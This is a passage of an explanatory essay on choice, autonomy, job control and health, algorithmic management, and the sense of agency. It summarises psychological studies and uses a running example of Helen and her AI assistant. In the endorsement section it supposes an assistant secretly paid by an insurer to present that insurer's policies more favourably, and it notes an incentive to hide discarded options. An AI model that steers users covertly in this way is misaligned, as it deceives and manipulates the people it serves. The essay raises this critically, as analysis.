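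This measure shows that she has stopped choosing, but not whether she chooses well. She would score 4.58 bits if she were so overwhelmed that she grabbed one of the 24 jars at random on every visit, but zero if she found her favourite and bought it every time.

More options can also leave a person worse off when comparing them takes effort. Suppose Helen wants cheaper home insurance, and reading a policy takes her five minutes, which she values at $1. With four policies on offer, the best one saves her $60, so she is $56 ahead after reading them all. With 40 on offer, the best saves her $90, but reading them all takes $40 worth of her time, so she is only $50 ahead. The extra policies couldn't leave her worse off if she could tell without effort which ones to ignore.

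Felt control can change separately from both, as the aerobics study suggests.

### Should an assistant narrow the list?

If an assistant reads all 40 policies and shows Helen the best four, she only has to read those four and ends up $86 ahead. Whether she loses control by seeing fewer options depends on who set the criteria and whether she can still look at the other 36.

If Helen asked for a low price and quick payment of claims, and can open the full list at any time, the shortlist is a form of proxy control. She can still choose any of the 40 policies, so her channel capacity over which policy she gets is still 5.32 bits. If the assistant used criteria she never saw and she can't access the other 36, her capacity falls to 2 bits, and the assistant may have removed the policy she would have wanted. A shortlist can also steer her without her noticing.

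People tend to resent losing options they know about. The psychologist Jack Brehm called this reactance, and found that an option becomes more attractive when someone takes it away. In the studies that Patall and colleagues combined, having a choice had a larger advantage over having none when the people without a choice knew the alternatives (0.36 standard deviations) than when they didn't (0.24). This difference also disappeared in the analysis that allowed for real differences between studies. If the difference is real, designers have an awkward incentive to hide the options an assistant has discarded, because users might feel better while having less control.

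The reaction also depends on who does the choosing. In a 1999 study by Iyengar and Lepper, which Patall and colleagues include, white American children spent the most free time on an activity when they had chosen its details themselves. Asian American children spent 1.15 standard deviations more time on it when they had chosen than when a stranger had, but 1.06 standard deviations less than when someone they trusted had. In a later study, choosing for themselves increased Chinese students' reported motivation only if they were not close to the mother or teacher who would otherwise have chosen.

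Those studies tested children's reactions to other people, so they are only weak evidence about adults using software. Still, whether a shortlist feels like help or interference might depend on whether the user trusts the assistant. Trust is a poor guide to actual control, though, because a user could trust an assistant that discards the best policies.

An assistant can also make a long list easier to use without cutting it. It could first ask Helen what she wants, since people with clear preferences tend to benefit from having more options. For insurance, it might be enough to ask about the price, the deductible (the part of each claim she pays herself) and how quickly the company pays. She would then be making a few choices in a row, which Patall and colleagues found increased motivation the most. The assistant could then sort all 40 policies by her answers and show only the features she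 had asked about. If she later decided she could afford a higher deductible, she could change that answer and see which policies moved up.

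## Can a person depend on help and still be autonomous?

Suppose Helen gets tired of comparing insurance policies and tells her assistant to pick one every year without asking her. She has given up a choice willingly, for reasons she could explain. Under psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, willing dependence like this is compatible with autonomy. Critics doubt that willingness is enough, because people can come to accept arrangements that others have pushed on them.

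### Needs and motives

According to self-determination theory, people in every culture need autonomy, competence and relatedness. Autonomy is feeling that one acts willingly, competence is feeling effective, and relatedness is feeling connected to people one cares about. Competence is the need closest to perceived control, while autonomy concerns why a person acts.

The theory ranks people's reasons for acting by how far they have made those reasons their own. Helen might pay a bill on time for any of these reasons:

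- **External:** she wants to avoid the late fee.
- **Introjected:** she would feel guilty or ashamed if she paid late.
- **Identified:** she thinks it is important to pay what she owes.
- **Integrated:** paying promptly also fits with her other values, which she has thought through.
- **Intrinsic:** she enjoys doing her accounts.

Deci and Ryan regard the first two as pressure, even though guilt comes from inside the person. Researchers ask people to rate several reasons and combine the answers. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013), in *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents*, used ratings from 1 to 5 and this formula:

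Score = 3 × identified − introjected − 2 × external

Suppose Helen rates her reasons for leaving her bills to the assistant as 4 for identified, 2 for introjected and 1 for external. The weights are 3, −1 and −2, so her score is 12 − 2 − 2 = 8. Her neighbour uses the same assistant because his bank closed its branch and its phone line. He rates the three kinds of reason 2, 2 and 5, so his score is 6 − 2 − 10 = −6. They depend on the assistant equally, but only Helen does so autonomously. Because the weights add up to zero, someone who agrees strongly with every statement scores zero.

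### Independence, options and control

A patient with diabetes who gladly follows her doctor's plan depends on the doctor for every dose. If she understands the plan and wants what it is meant to achieve, she is autonomous but not independent. A person can also be independent without being autonomous. *Conceptualizing Parental Autonomy Support* (Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2007) mentions people who are independent only because those around them proved unreliable.

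Autonomy doesn't require many options either, and having many doesn't guarantee it. A teenager whose parents insist on a cycle helmet has no choice about it, but may wear it willingly once they explain why. Helen could have 200 hotels to choose from and still book her cousin's, which she dislikes, because she would feel guilty staying anywhere else.

Autonomy is also different from control over outcomes. A salesman who can reliably raise his sales by making more calls has a lot of objective control, but he has little autonomy if he makes the calls only because his manager threatens to fire him. The patient may have a lot of autonomy but little objective control if her illness responds poorly to treatment.

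### Evidence from families

Much of the evidence comes from research on teenagers. Psychologists first defined teenagers' autonomy as independence from their parents. *Autonomy in adolescence* (Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste, 2024) traces that definition to the psychoanalyst Peter Blos.

Soenens and colleagues asked Belgian students about two kinds of parenting. One promoted independence, for example by pushing students to think independently. The other supported volition, for example by letting students choose their own direction in life. The researchers tested how well each predicted adjustment, a combined measure of self-esteem, social well-being and a lack of depressive symptoms. The table shows the difference in adjustment, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in each kind of parenting, with the other held constant.

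| Participants | Promoting independence | Supporting volition |
|---|---|---|
| 390 university students | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 495 university students | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 153 pupils aged 14 to 16 | −0.15 | 0.46 |

All the figures for supporting volition differed significantly from zero, while none of those for promoting independence did. But four of the six statements in the volition scale are about parents letting the student choose or decide. The study therefore shows that allowing freedom matters more than urging independence, but it provides less evidence about endorsing what one does without having other options. Parents may also give more freedom to teenagers who are already doing well.

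*On the Association between Adolescent Autonomy and Psychosocial Functioning* (Van Petegem, Beyers and colleagues, 2012) asked 707 Belgian students more directly about their reasons. The students recorded who decided 20 issues at home, from what they wore to whether they smoked. They then rated their reasons for deciding some issues mostly by themselves and for leaving others mostly to their parents. Students who decided more for themselves were hardly more likely to endorse doing so (the correlation was 0.09).

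Self-esteem had the following correlations:

| | Correlation with self-esteem |
|---|---|
| Deciding more issues alone | 0.10 |
| Relying on parents willingly | 0.13 |
| Relying on parents under external pressure | −0.23 |
| Deciding alone under external pressure | −0.27 |

Being forced to decide alone was associated with low self-esteem at least as strongly as being forced to depend on others. Willing dependence was associated with slightly higher self-esteem, but accounted for less than 2% of the variation in it. The evidence that pressure is harmful is therefore stronger than the evidence that willing dependence is beneficial.

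Van Petegem and colleagues also describe a 2009 study of where young adults lived. Those who lived alone tended to report greater well-being than those who lived with their parents. Once the researchers took into account people's reasons for living where they did, living alone no longer predicted well-being, but the reasons did.

### Is autonomy a Western value?

Cultural psychologists such as Hazel Markus, Shinobu Kitayama and Joan Miller have questioned whether autonomy matters equally everywhere. In their view, people in societies that emphasise duty and harmony may gain little from it. Two studies seem to support them. In the experiment with Asian American children, the children spent more time on an activity when someone they trusted had chosen its details. In a 1996 study by Lamborn and colleagues, leaving decisions to parents was associated with worse adjustment among European American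 teenagers but better adjustment among African American ones.

Defenders of the theory reply that these studies varied who made the decision, not whether the child endorsed it. A child who trusts her mother may be glad to do what her mother chose.

Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003), in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*, tested this reply with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Participants rated their reasons for following individualist practices, such as cultivating a personal identity, and collectivist ones, such as maintaining group harmony. People with more autonomous reasons reported greater well-being across the four countries and among both men and women.

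Chirkov (2008), in *Culture, Personal Autonomy and Individualism*, added students from Brazil and Canada and found the same relationship in every country. Autonomy scores also didn't follow the usual division between individualist and collectivist countries. A positive score means that autonomous reasons outweighed pressure. For practices such as cultivating a personal identity, South Korean students averaged 5.48 and American students 4.62. For practices such as sacrificing self-interest for the group, Turkish students averaged 2.30 and American students −0.71.

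Russian and Brazilian students reported less support for their autonomy than American and Canadian students did. But in all four countries, students whose parents supported their autonomy more had higher well-being. Each additional standard deviation of parental support went with an increase in well-being of 0.39 standard deviations in Russia and the United States, 0.36 in Brazil and 0.35 in Canada. Chirkov calls the results unequivocal, although support from teachers significantly predicted well-being only in Canada.

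Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern among 573 Chinese teenagers. Well-being was related to how autonomous the teenagers' reasons were, both for deciding alone (0.13) and for depending on their parents (0.26), but not to how much they decided alone (−0.02). These relationships were no different for teenagers with more collectivist values.

The figure of 0.26 combines several motives, so it doesn't isolate the link between willing dependence and well-being. When Chen and colleagues entered each motive separately, dependence under external pressure was directly linked to lower well-being (−0.29), while willing dependence was linked to well-being only indirectly, through greater satisfaction of the three needs. Contrary to the theory, teenagers who decided alone out of guilt or pride reported greater satisfaction of their needs.

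These studies are good evidence that endorsing one's actions goes with well-being outside the West too, at least among students, but weaker evidence that autonomy is a universal need. Fitting into their culture might make people both happy and likely to endorse what they do. Soenens, Vansteenkiste and Van Petegem (2015) object that extreme relativism would leave psychologists unable to call any parenting practice harmful. That would be unwelcome, but it doesn't show that relativism is false.

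### Endorsement or resignation?

Helen's neighbour scored −6 because his bank left him no alternative. Suppose after a year he has told himself that banking by phone was always a nuisance. He now gives ratings of 4, 2 and 3, so his score is 12 − 2 − 6 = 4. He has no more options than before, but his dependence now counts as autonomous on the questionnaire.

The philosopher Jon Elster called such changes adaptive preferences and compared them to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. They can distort the correlations as well as individual scores. If resigned people report both that they endorse their lives and that they are content, the two answers will correlate even if endorsement doesn't make anyone happier. Soenens and colleagues (2007) acknowledge that relying on self-reports may have made some associations look stronger than they are.

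Defenders can reply that the questionnaires include questions about fear and guilt, which detect people who go along with something unwillingly. They can also point to behaviour, such as how people spent their free time in the experiments on choice. A similar test for the neighbour would be to reopen the phone line and see whether he uses it. If he stays with the assistant even though he could easily go back to the phone line, his endorsement is more credible.

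### When someone else produces the endorsement

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals because they can want to have, or not to have, the desires that move them. He compared two drug addicts, one who wishes his craving did not control him and one who is glad to have it. Both take the drug, but only the second has the will he wants. In the 1970s, Gerald Dworkin similarly proposed that people are autonomous when, on reflection, they identify with their motives. This explains why the patient who gladly follows her doctor's plan is autonomous and the frightened salesman is not.

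But someone else can shape what a person identifies with. Suppose an insurer secretly pays the company behind Helen's assistant, and for months the assistant presents that insurer's policies a little more favourably. Helen comes to prefer them. When she thinks about it, she is happy with her preference and with how she chooses insurance. She would score as high on an autonomy questionnaire as someone who had compared the insurers fairly.

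Frankfurt held that it does not matter how people came to identify with their desires. Dworkin disagreed and added a condition he called procedural independence, which rules out influences that undermine a person's ability to reflect, such as deception and hypnotic suggestion. The condition excludes the insurer's secret payments. But parents, teachers and friends also shape people's preferences, so Dworkin needs a way to distinguish acceptable influences from unacceptable ones.

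In 1991, John Christman proposed testing a desire by asking whether the person would have resisted the process that formed it if she had paid attention to that process. Helen would probably object if she learned about the payments, so her preference fails the test. She would probably not mind learning that a friend's honest recommendation had persuaded her instead. The test is less reliable when the influence has also changed the standards she uses to judge it. A person brought up to believe that obedience is always right may approve of that upbringing because of what it taught her.

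For an AI assistant, high autonomy scores can't show that users' endorsement is their own. Designers would also have to know how the assistant influenced users' preferences, and whether users would accept that influence if they knew about it.

### The three needs among people who use AI

Students using AI tend to report more benefit to competence and autonomy than to relatedness. In *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026), students reported the most relief from feeling incompetent, a more moderate improvement in autonomy and the least improvement in relatedness. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes similar findings from earlier research. In interviews, students said they could choose when, how and at what pace to get help.

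Feeling competent with an assistant is different from being able to manage without it. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of people who talk to chatbots about their problems, users reported learning to cope with stress, but the paper warns that their sense of competence may be misleading. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults themselves linked dependence on chatbots to losing abilities.

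Delegating judgement seems to threaten autonomy more than delegating chores. One programmer in *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025) felt more autonomous with AI because it took over boring details and left time for designing software. Another admitted to becoming lazier and more dependent. Software students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) who had handed their judgement to AI described their work as empty and hollow, which the study attributes to a loss of both autonomy and competence. These are people's own accounts, so they show what can happen but not how often.

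Goals are a special case because people have to want them to pursue them. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) reports that a language model can write better-formed personal goals than people do, but that people feel less ownership of them. The study suggests that people feel a goal is theirs when they write it because they have to think about what matters and decide what to commit to. It also notes that people can adopt a goal from someone else, as the diabetic patient did.

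People's needs can also be satisfied and frustrated at the same time. *From Adoption to Continuance* followed university language teachers who used generative AI. At first their needs were partly satisfied and considerably frustrated. Later they reported high satisfaction but still moderate frustration. A single average score would hide the remaining frustration.

### Relying on an assistant willingly

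According to this theory, Helen's autonomy depends more on her reasons for delegating than on how many tasks she delegates. She is autonomous if she hands her bills to the assistant because she would rather spend Sunday evenings with friends, but less autonomous if she uses it because her employer insists or because she would feel foolish being the only person she knows without one.

The research on parents suggests that an assistant could support Helen's autonomy by asking what she wants, explaining its recommendations and letting her refuse them. It also suggests a risk in making her pay her own bills to keep her in practice. This would increase her independence, but it would pressure her if she had not agreed to it. The assistant could instead offer her the practice and explain why it might be useful.

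But autonomy is only one of the three needs. Helen may be willing to rely on the assistant and still feel less competent than before. She may also feel less connected to others if she no longer asks her neighbour for help with difficult letters. The theory provides no way to weigh a gain in one need against a loss in another.

Helen's willingness may also change. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that being able to accept or reject an AI system's output doesn't by itself give people control over what the system does, and examines whether they can revise their earlier instructions. Helen may have been right to let the assistant choose her insurance, but she needs to be able to take the decision back if she changes her mind.

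## How does control over work affect health, and what does algorithmic management change?

Many people have less say over what they do at work than anywhere else. General beliefs about control correlate only weakly with income and education, but studies of work let us compare felt and actual control more closely. Researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of employees for years and recorded who became ill. In some of these studies, managers or outside experts also rated how much control each job allowed, so we can compare their ratings with the workers' own.

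### Karasek's four types of job

In the 1970s, some researchers studied pressure at work and others studied freedom at work, and their results often conflicted. Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, argued that each group was leaving out half of the explanation. Job demands are the workload, time pressure and conflicts that a worker faces. Decision latitude is the worker's authority over decisions together with the scope to use and develop skills. Dividing each into low and high gives four types of job:

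| | Low demands | High demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Low latitude** | Passive | High-strain |
| **High latitude** | Low-strain | Active |

High-strain jobs put people under pressure to act but give them little latitude to decide how. Karasek expected this to cause exhaustion, anxiety and depression. Active jobs are just as demanding, but workers can meet the demands in their own way and learn from doing so. People in passive jobs face few demands and make few decisions, so Karasek expected them to become less active and solve fewer problems.

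Suppose a clerk at Helen's insurer has to process 60 claims a day in a fixed order, following a script. She has a high-strain job. If she could choose the order and settle small claims on her own authority, she would have an active job, even with the same 60 claims. Karasek's main practical lesson was that employers could reduce strain by increasing latitude, without reducing output.

Karasek tested the model on national surveys of working men in the United States and Sweden. An estimated 43% of men in the most straining tenth of American jobs had relatively severe symptoms of depression, compared with 17% in the least straining tenth. The Swedish figures were 30% and 11%. The Swedish men answered the survey in both 1968 and 1974, and symptoms became less common among those whose jobs had become less straining.

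It is less clear whether the combination of high demands and low latitude does any special harm. Karasek's simplest formula was a subtraction:

Strain = demands − latitude

If strain is demands minus latitude, with low counted as 1 and high as 3, a high-strain job scores 2, passive and active jobs score 0, and a low-strain job scores −2. Raising latitude from 1 to 3 then lowers strain by two points whether demands are high or low. A stronger version of the theory holds that latitude acts as a buffer, helping most when demands are high.

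Karasek found only moderate evidence that high demands and low control together cause more strain than their separate effects would, and *Karasek's (1979) job demands-control model* (2010) describes most of the later research as inconsistent. Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026), in *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease*, reviewed 26 studies of heart disease. Three of them tested whether the combination raised the risk by more than the separate effects, and none found a significant difference.

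### Workers' and managers' ratings in Whitehall II

The best-known study of control at work is Whitehall II, which began in 1985 with 10,308 civil servants aged 35 to 55 in 20 London departments. Participants answered questions about their jobs at the start and twice more in the following years, and personnel managers also assessed the jobs at the start. Bosma, Marmot and colleagues (1997) compared both kinds of rating with new cases of heart disease over an average of 5.3 years.

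Low control at work predicted heart disease whether workers or managers had rated the level of control. A review by Karen Belkic and colleagues, part of a chapter on work and heart disease by Steenland and others, gives the odds ratios below for men. An odds ratio of 1.55 means 55% higher odds of a coronary event, which here includes chest pain typical of heart disease.

| | Workers' own reports | Managers' assessments |
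|---|---|---|
| Low control | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| Job strain (high demands and low control) | 1.45 | No significant link |

People who reported low control at work on two occasions three years apart had 1.93 times the odds of heart disease compared with those who reported high control both times (confidence interval 1.34 to 2.77). Bosma and colleagues found that employment grade, a gloomy temperament and standard risk factors such as smoking did not explain the difference. Job demands alone did not predict heart disease.

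The managers' ratings matter because many of the coronary events were chest pain that the civil servants themselves reported. A pessimistic person might be more likely to report both low control at work and chest pain, which would link the two even if control had no effect. A manager's rating of the job doesn't depend on the worker's mood in the same way.

### Larger studies and smaller effects

Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues (2012), in *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease*, combined individual records of 197,473 people from 13 European studies, including Whitehall II. Of these people, 15% had self-reported job strain. Over an average of 7.5 years, 2,358 people had a first heart attack or died of coronary disease. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast new cases occur in two groups, was 1.23 for job strain (1.10 to 1.37). That is roughly 19 cases a year per 10,000 people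 with job strain, compared with 15 per 10,000 without it.

The hazard ratio fell to 1.17 when Kivimäki and colleagues adjusted for social position. It was also higher in published data (1.43) than in unpublished data (1.16), which suggests that journals had favoured striking results. If job strain does cause heart disease, it would account for about 3.4% of cases.

The link became slightly stronger, at 1.31, when the researchers left out heart disease cases from the first three years. This is evidence against the objection that early heart disease might have made people find their jobs harder and so changed their answers.

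Bonde and colleagues included newer studies and required all of them to adjust for social position. Their averages are lower still:

| | Relative risk of heart disease | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | 1.03 | 0.96 to 1.11 |
| Low control | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.18 |
| Job strain, all studies | 1.14 | 1.06 to 1.23 |
| Job strain, workers' own reports | 1.18 | 1.06 to 1.32 |
| Job strain, scores by occupation | 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.13 |

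Low control has a clearer link with heart disease than high demands do. The figure for job strain, which combines the two, is about what multiplying their separate figures gives (1.03 × 1.10 = 1.13), although the figures come from partly different sets of studies. Again, there is little sign that the combination does extra harm.

### Scores by occupation

The last row of the table comes from studies that gave everyone in an occupation the same score, usually an average from a separate survey, so a worker's own mood or health couldn't affect it. The excess risk in these studies was a third of that in studies using workers' own reports (6% versus 18%), which could mean that bias inflates the estimates based on self-reports.

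But occupational scores hide differences between people with the same job title. Suppose low control raises the risk of heart disease from 10 cases per 1,000 people to 15. Suppose also that 70% of workers in one occupation have low control, compared with 30% in another.

First occupation: 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 = 13.5 cases per 1,000

Second occupation: 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.5 cases per 1,000

Comparing the occupations gives a relative risk of 1.17, although the true figure for individuals is 1.5. The weaker results could therefore come from less bias, blurred scores, or both. According to the review in a chapter by Steenland and colleagues, including Karasek, the blurring is worst for demands, which vary more within occupations than between them.

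Studies that score occupations on control alone have had mixed results. The same review describes a 25-year study of 1,683 men at the Western Electric company in Chicago. Men in occupations with high decision latitude were 24% less likely to die of heart disease, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for education. In another study, of 3,575 American men, those in the quarter of occupations with the most control had 29% lower odds of heart disease than those in the quarter with the least, even after adjustment for education. But the link was not significant when the researchers analysed manual and office workers separately.

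### Is it control or social class?

People with little control at work also tend to have less education and money, and often had harder childhoods, all of which could affect their hearts. Rugulies, Framke and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, followed 1.6 million Danish employees using occupational scores. Bonde and colleagues report that job strain predicted heart disease in this study after adjustment for income, but not after further adjustment for education. Nor did more years in high-strain jobs consistently raise the risk, although one would expect them to if strain caused heart disease.

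However, adjusting for class can also remove a real effect. If clerks have more heart disease than senior officials partly because clerks have less control, comparing only people of the same grade leaves out that part of the effect. *Contribution of job control and other risk factors to social variations* (1997) instead compared grades in the Whitehall II data before and after adjusting for low control. The lowest grade had 1.5 times the highest grade's odds of heart disease before the adjustment and 1.2 times after it. These figures could mean that control explains much of the effect of class, or that it is a good marker of class.

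An experiment could separate them, but nobody has completed a large workplace trial with heart disease as the outcome. The closest evidence concerns blood pressure. In a study of 195 American men, reviewed in Steenland and colleagues' chapter, those with job strain both at the start and three years later had systolic pressure at work about 11 points higher than men with strain at neither time. Among men whose job strain had ended, systolic pressure fell by about 5 points. These results are consistent with strain raising blood pressure, though men who leave straining jobs may differ from those who stay.

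### Does felt or actual control do the work?

Most questionnaire items about decision latitude concern the job itself, such as whether it is repetitive or lets people make their own decisions. A worker's answers therefore reflect both how that person feels and how much control the job actually allows, which the worker is well placed to know. In Karasek's Swedish data, workers' reports of the skill their jobs required correlated at 0.64 to 0.69 with expert ratings, and both measures gave about the same results for health.

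*Discrepancy between objective and subjective measures of job stress and sickness absence* (2010) offers the most direct comparison of workers' own ratings of their jobs with those of external assessors, in 6,997 members of the Whitehall II study. Members took 13% more short periods of sick leave if they reported a faster pace than the assessors did, and 14% more if they reported more conflicting demands. A gap between the two ratings of decision latitude made almost no difference (2%).

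If feeling powerless caused most of the harm, people who felt they had less latitude than the assessors saw should have had more sickness absence, but they did not. Managers' ratings of low control also predicted heart disease nearly as well as workers' own ratings. Together, these findings suggest that actual latitude, or something that goes with it such as education, matters more than felt control. But sickness absence and heart disease are different outcomes, and the effect on heart disease is probably small if it exists at all. Felt control may still matter for stress in the moment, as it did for people who had a button to stop the noise and never pressed it.

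### When software is the manager

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, monitoring workers or evaluating their performance. At Helen's insurer, a program might assign the clerk her next claim, allow her six minutes for it, record her pauses and rank her against her colleagues. In Karasek's terms, this would raise the demands on her and lower her decision latitude.

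Such software is already common. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90% of American firms had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, and the average across four European countries was 79%. Use was lower in Japan, where 32% of firms used such tools for monitoring, 25% for instruction and 11% for evaluation, according to an OECD brief. These figures are shares of firms, so they don't measure how many employees the software manages or how strictly.

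*The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) used an official telephone survey of 27,242 workers in the European Union, Norway and Iceland. Respondents reported whether their organisation used digital devices to monitor them, to allocate their tasks or shifts automatically, or to have third parties rate their performance. About 41% reported none of these and 8% reported all three.

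Each additional function was associated with 6% higher odds of people reporting stress, depression or anxiety caused or worsened by their work. The odds were also 6% higher for fatigue, 7% higher for accidents, 8% higher for muscle and joint problems, and 11% higher for headaches or eyestrain. Only monitoring was significantly linked to all five.

These differences are small partly because Müller and colleagues held constant the number of other stressors that workers reported, including time pressure and lack of autonomy. If software harms people by speeding up their work and taking away decisions, that adjustment removes much of the harm from the result. The remaining differences may come from the discomfort of being watched or, for eyestrain, from more time at screens.

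A study of a more heavily managed industry found larger differences. Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 978 Swedish drivers and warehouse workers in 2024 for *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*. Severe psychological distress was 2.12 times as common among those with high exposure to algorithmic management as among those with little or none. Accidents that led to sick leave were 1.92 times as common, and frequent muscle or joint pain was 1.54 times as common. The difference in sleep problems was not significant.

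Only 84 people were in the high-exposure group, and the researchers recruited mainly through Facebook and Instagram, where workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Class may also affect the results, as in the research on heart disease. Among workers born outside the OECD countries, 26% had high exposure, compared with 7% of other workers. Nilsson and colleagues adjusted for country of birth, income and education, but people with few alternatives may end up in worse jobs for reasons these variables don't capture.

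People answered each survey only once, so neither survey can show that the software came before the health problems. Firms may choose to monitor jobs that were already hard. The European survey dates from spring 2022, before most workplaces had today's AI systems.

Some evidence suggests that reduced control over work partly explains why algorithmic management is linked to poor health. *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* (2026) reports that frustrated autonomy statistically accounts for part of this link. A Norwegian survey summarised by the European policy foundation FEPS links algorithmic management to less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress, but also suggests that these effects depend on workplace conditions.

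Formal measures of empowerment could miss the harm from monitoring. A clerk whose software records every pause can still take a break, but now she gets a warning for it. Channel capacity does not include the penalties for an action, so it need not fall when monitoring begins. Effective empowerment would fall if she became so cautious that she worked the same way every day.

### When software leaves more to the worker

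Software can also increase discretion, although there is less evidence for this. *Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing* (2026) describes how an app that assigns orders lets food delivery workers concentrate on planning their routes, which can make them feel more autonomous. The same app may also track them continuously and set targets that force them to work faster.

Gig workers can often choose when to work too. According to *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time* (2026), a review combined with an analysis of online posts, this flexibility doesn't always amount to real autonomy, because changing pay rates, ratings and bonuses influence the choice. A courier can take the evening off, but she may not be able to afford it if most of the well-paid orders come then.

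Managers may be the clearest beneficiaries of algorithmic management in offices and warehouses. Many managers in the OECD survey said the software improved their decisions and their job satisfaction. Some also said they couldn't easily follow its logic or that it was unclear who was accountable, and 27% were concerned that it didn't adequately protect workers' health.

Giving workers a say in how their employer uses the software may help. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* cites Nordic evidence that the harms are smaller where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the research on latitude. 63% of firms say they consult workers, though mostly managers. In a Finnish survey described by FEPS, fewer than half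 of respondents felt they could influence decisions about algorithms.

The effect of algorithmic management also depends heavily on which decisions the software takes over. Helen's insurer could use it to gather the documents for each claim and point out missing ones, while the clerk chose the order of the claims and settled the small ones herself. She would still process 60 claims a day, but her job would be active instead of high-strain.

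## Do people feel that they are acting when a machine does part of the work?

When software gathers the documents and the clerk at Helen's insurer settles the claim, both contribute to the result. Surveys about decision latitude cover what the clerk may decide, but not her sense of agency, which is the feeling, while she works, that she is the one settling the claim. Psychologists have tested how this feeling changes when a machine takes over part of an action, and it usually weakens as the machine does more. But people can influence an outcome without feeling that they do, and can feel that a choice was their own when someone else steered it.

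### Predicting the effects of an action

According to the comparator model, the brain predicts what a person will see, hear and feel based on the commands it sends to the muscles, then compares that prediction with what happens. If you press a switch and a lamp lights up at once, the two match and you feel that you did it. If the lamp lights up two seconds later, you may wonder whether something else turned it on.

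The same predictions seem to dampen sensations that people cause themselves. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a theoretical paper on agency and stage magic, describes an experiment in which people moved one hand and robotic arms turned the movement into a touch on their other palm. The more the touch differed from the movement in timing or direction, the more intense it felt.

People can also feel some control over movements they didn't make, which prediction alone can't explain. In a 2004 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, people stood with their arms at their sides while someone behind them reached forward through the sleeves of their smock. Participants reported some control over the other person's arms, particularly when they heard instructions announcing each movement. Wegner argued that people infer they caused an event if they thought of it beforehand, the event matches the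 thought, and they see no other obvious cause.

Many psychologists therefore separate an immediate feeling of agency from a later judgement of agency. People notice the feeling mostly when something goes wrong. The judgement is a conclusion about who caused what, and it draws on beliefs and context. When Helen types a letter, she feels without thinking about it that she is making the words appear. When a refund arrives a month later, she can only judge whether her letter was the reason.

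### Intentional binding

Researchers can measure the judgement by asking for a rating. The feeling is harder to measure, because a person who stops to think about it is already making a judgement. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported an indirect method. When people press a button that causes a beep, they perceive the press as later and the beep as earlier than they were. Haggard called this intentional binding. When magnetic brain stimulation moved people's fingers instead, the movement and the beep seemed further apart.

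*I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) used this method to compare two ways of giving a computer a command. Eighteen people watched a fast clock and reported where its hand was when they acted or when they heard a beep that came a quarter of a second after the action. The table shows how far the reported time of each event shifted compared with trials in which that event happened alone.

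| | Pressing a button | Tapping one's own arm |
|---|---|---|
| Action seemed later by | 7 ms | 30 ms |
| Beep seemed earlier by | 36 ms | 80 ms |
| Total binding | 43 ms | 109 ms |

Coyle and colleagues concluded that people have a stronger sense of agency when they tap their skin. But a tap on the arm is felt in two places, which might make it easier to time.

Other experiments cast doubt on whether binding depends on intention at all. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports that mechanical causes also produce binding. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* found equally strong binding in virtual reality with and without an intentional action, when the timing and position of what people perceived were the same.

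*The sense of agency in near and far space* (Kong, Vernet and Farnè, 2026) reanalysed an experiment with a virtual light bulb. Sometimes people pressed a button to turn it on, sometimes the experimenter pushed their finger onto the button, and sometimes the bulb lit up without any press. People judged the delay to be shorter when there was a press, but it didn't matter who had decided to press.

Binding seems to depend on what people believe about cause and effect. According to *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024), it disappears when people think the two events are unconnected. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that this also explains the magnetic stimulation result, perhaps because people see no reason why a twitch would cause a beep.

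The link with the comparator model is doubtful as well. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (Desantis, Hughes and Waszak, 2012) found that being able to predict which effect would follow an action didn't change the binding. Binding also doesn't always grow with control. In *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025), people learned when to harvest a virtual crop, and under some conditions their binding weakened as they learned. Seghezzi and colleagues also cite a 2019 meta-analysis that did find effects of intention and of other factors, such as predictability. Binding is therefore better evidence that people perceive two events as cause and effect than that they feel they caused the second one.

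### Autopilots and mouse pointers

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues asked 13 people with no particular flying expertise to steer a simulated aircraft around other planes. The computer always detected the danger, and the researchers varied whether the person or the computer carried out the remaining three steps.

| Level of automation | Choosing a new heading | Entering it | Engaging it |
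|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

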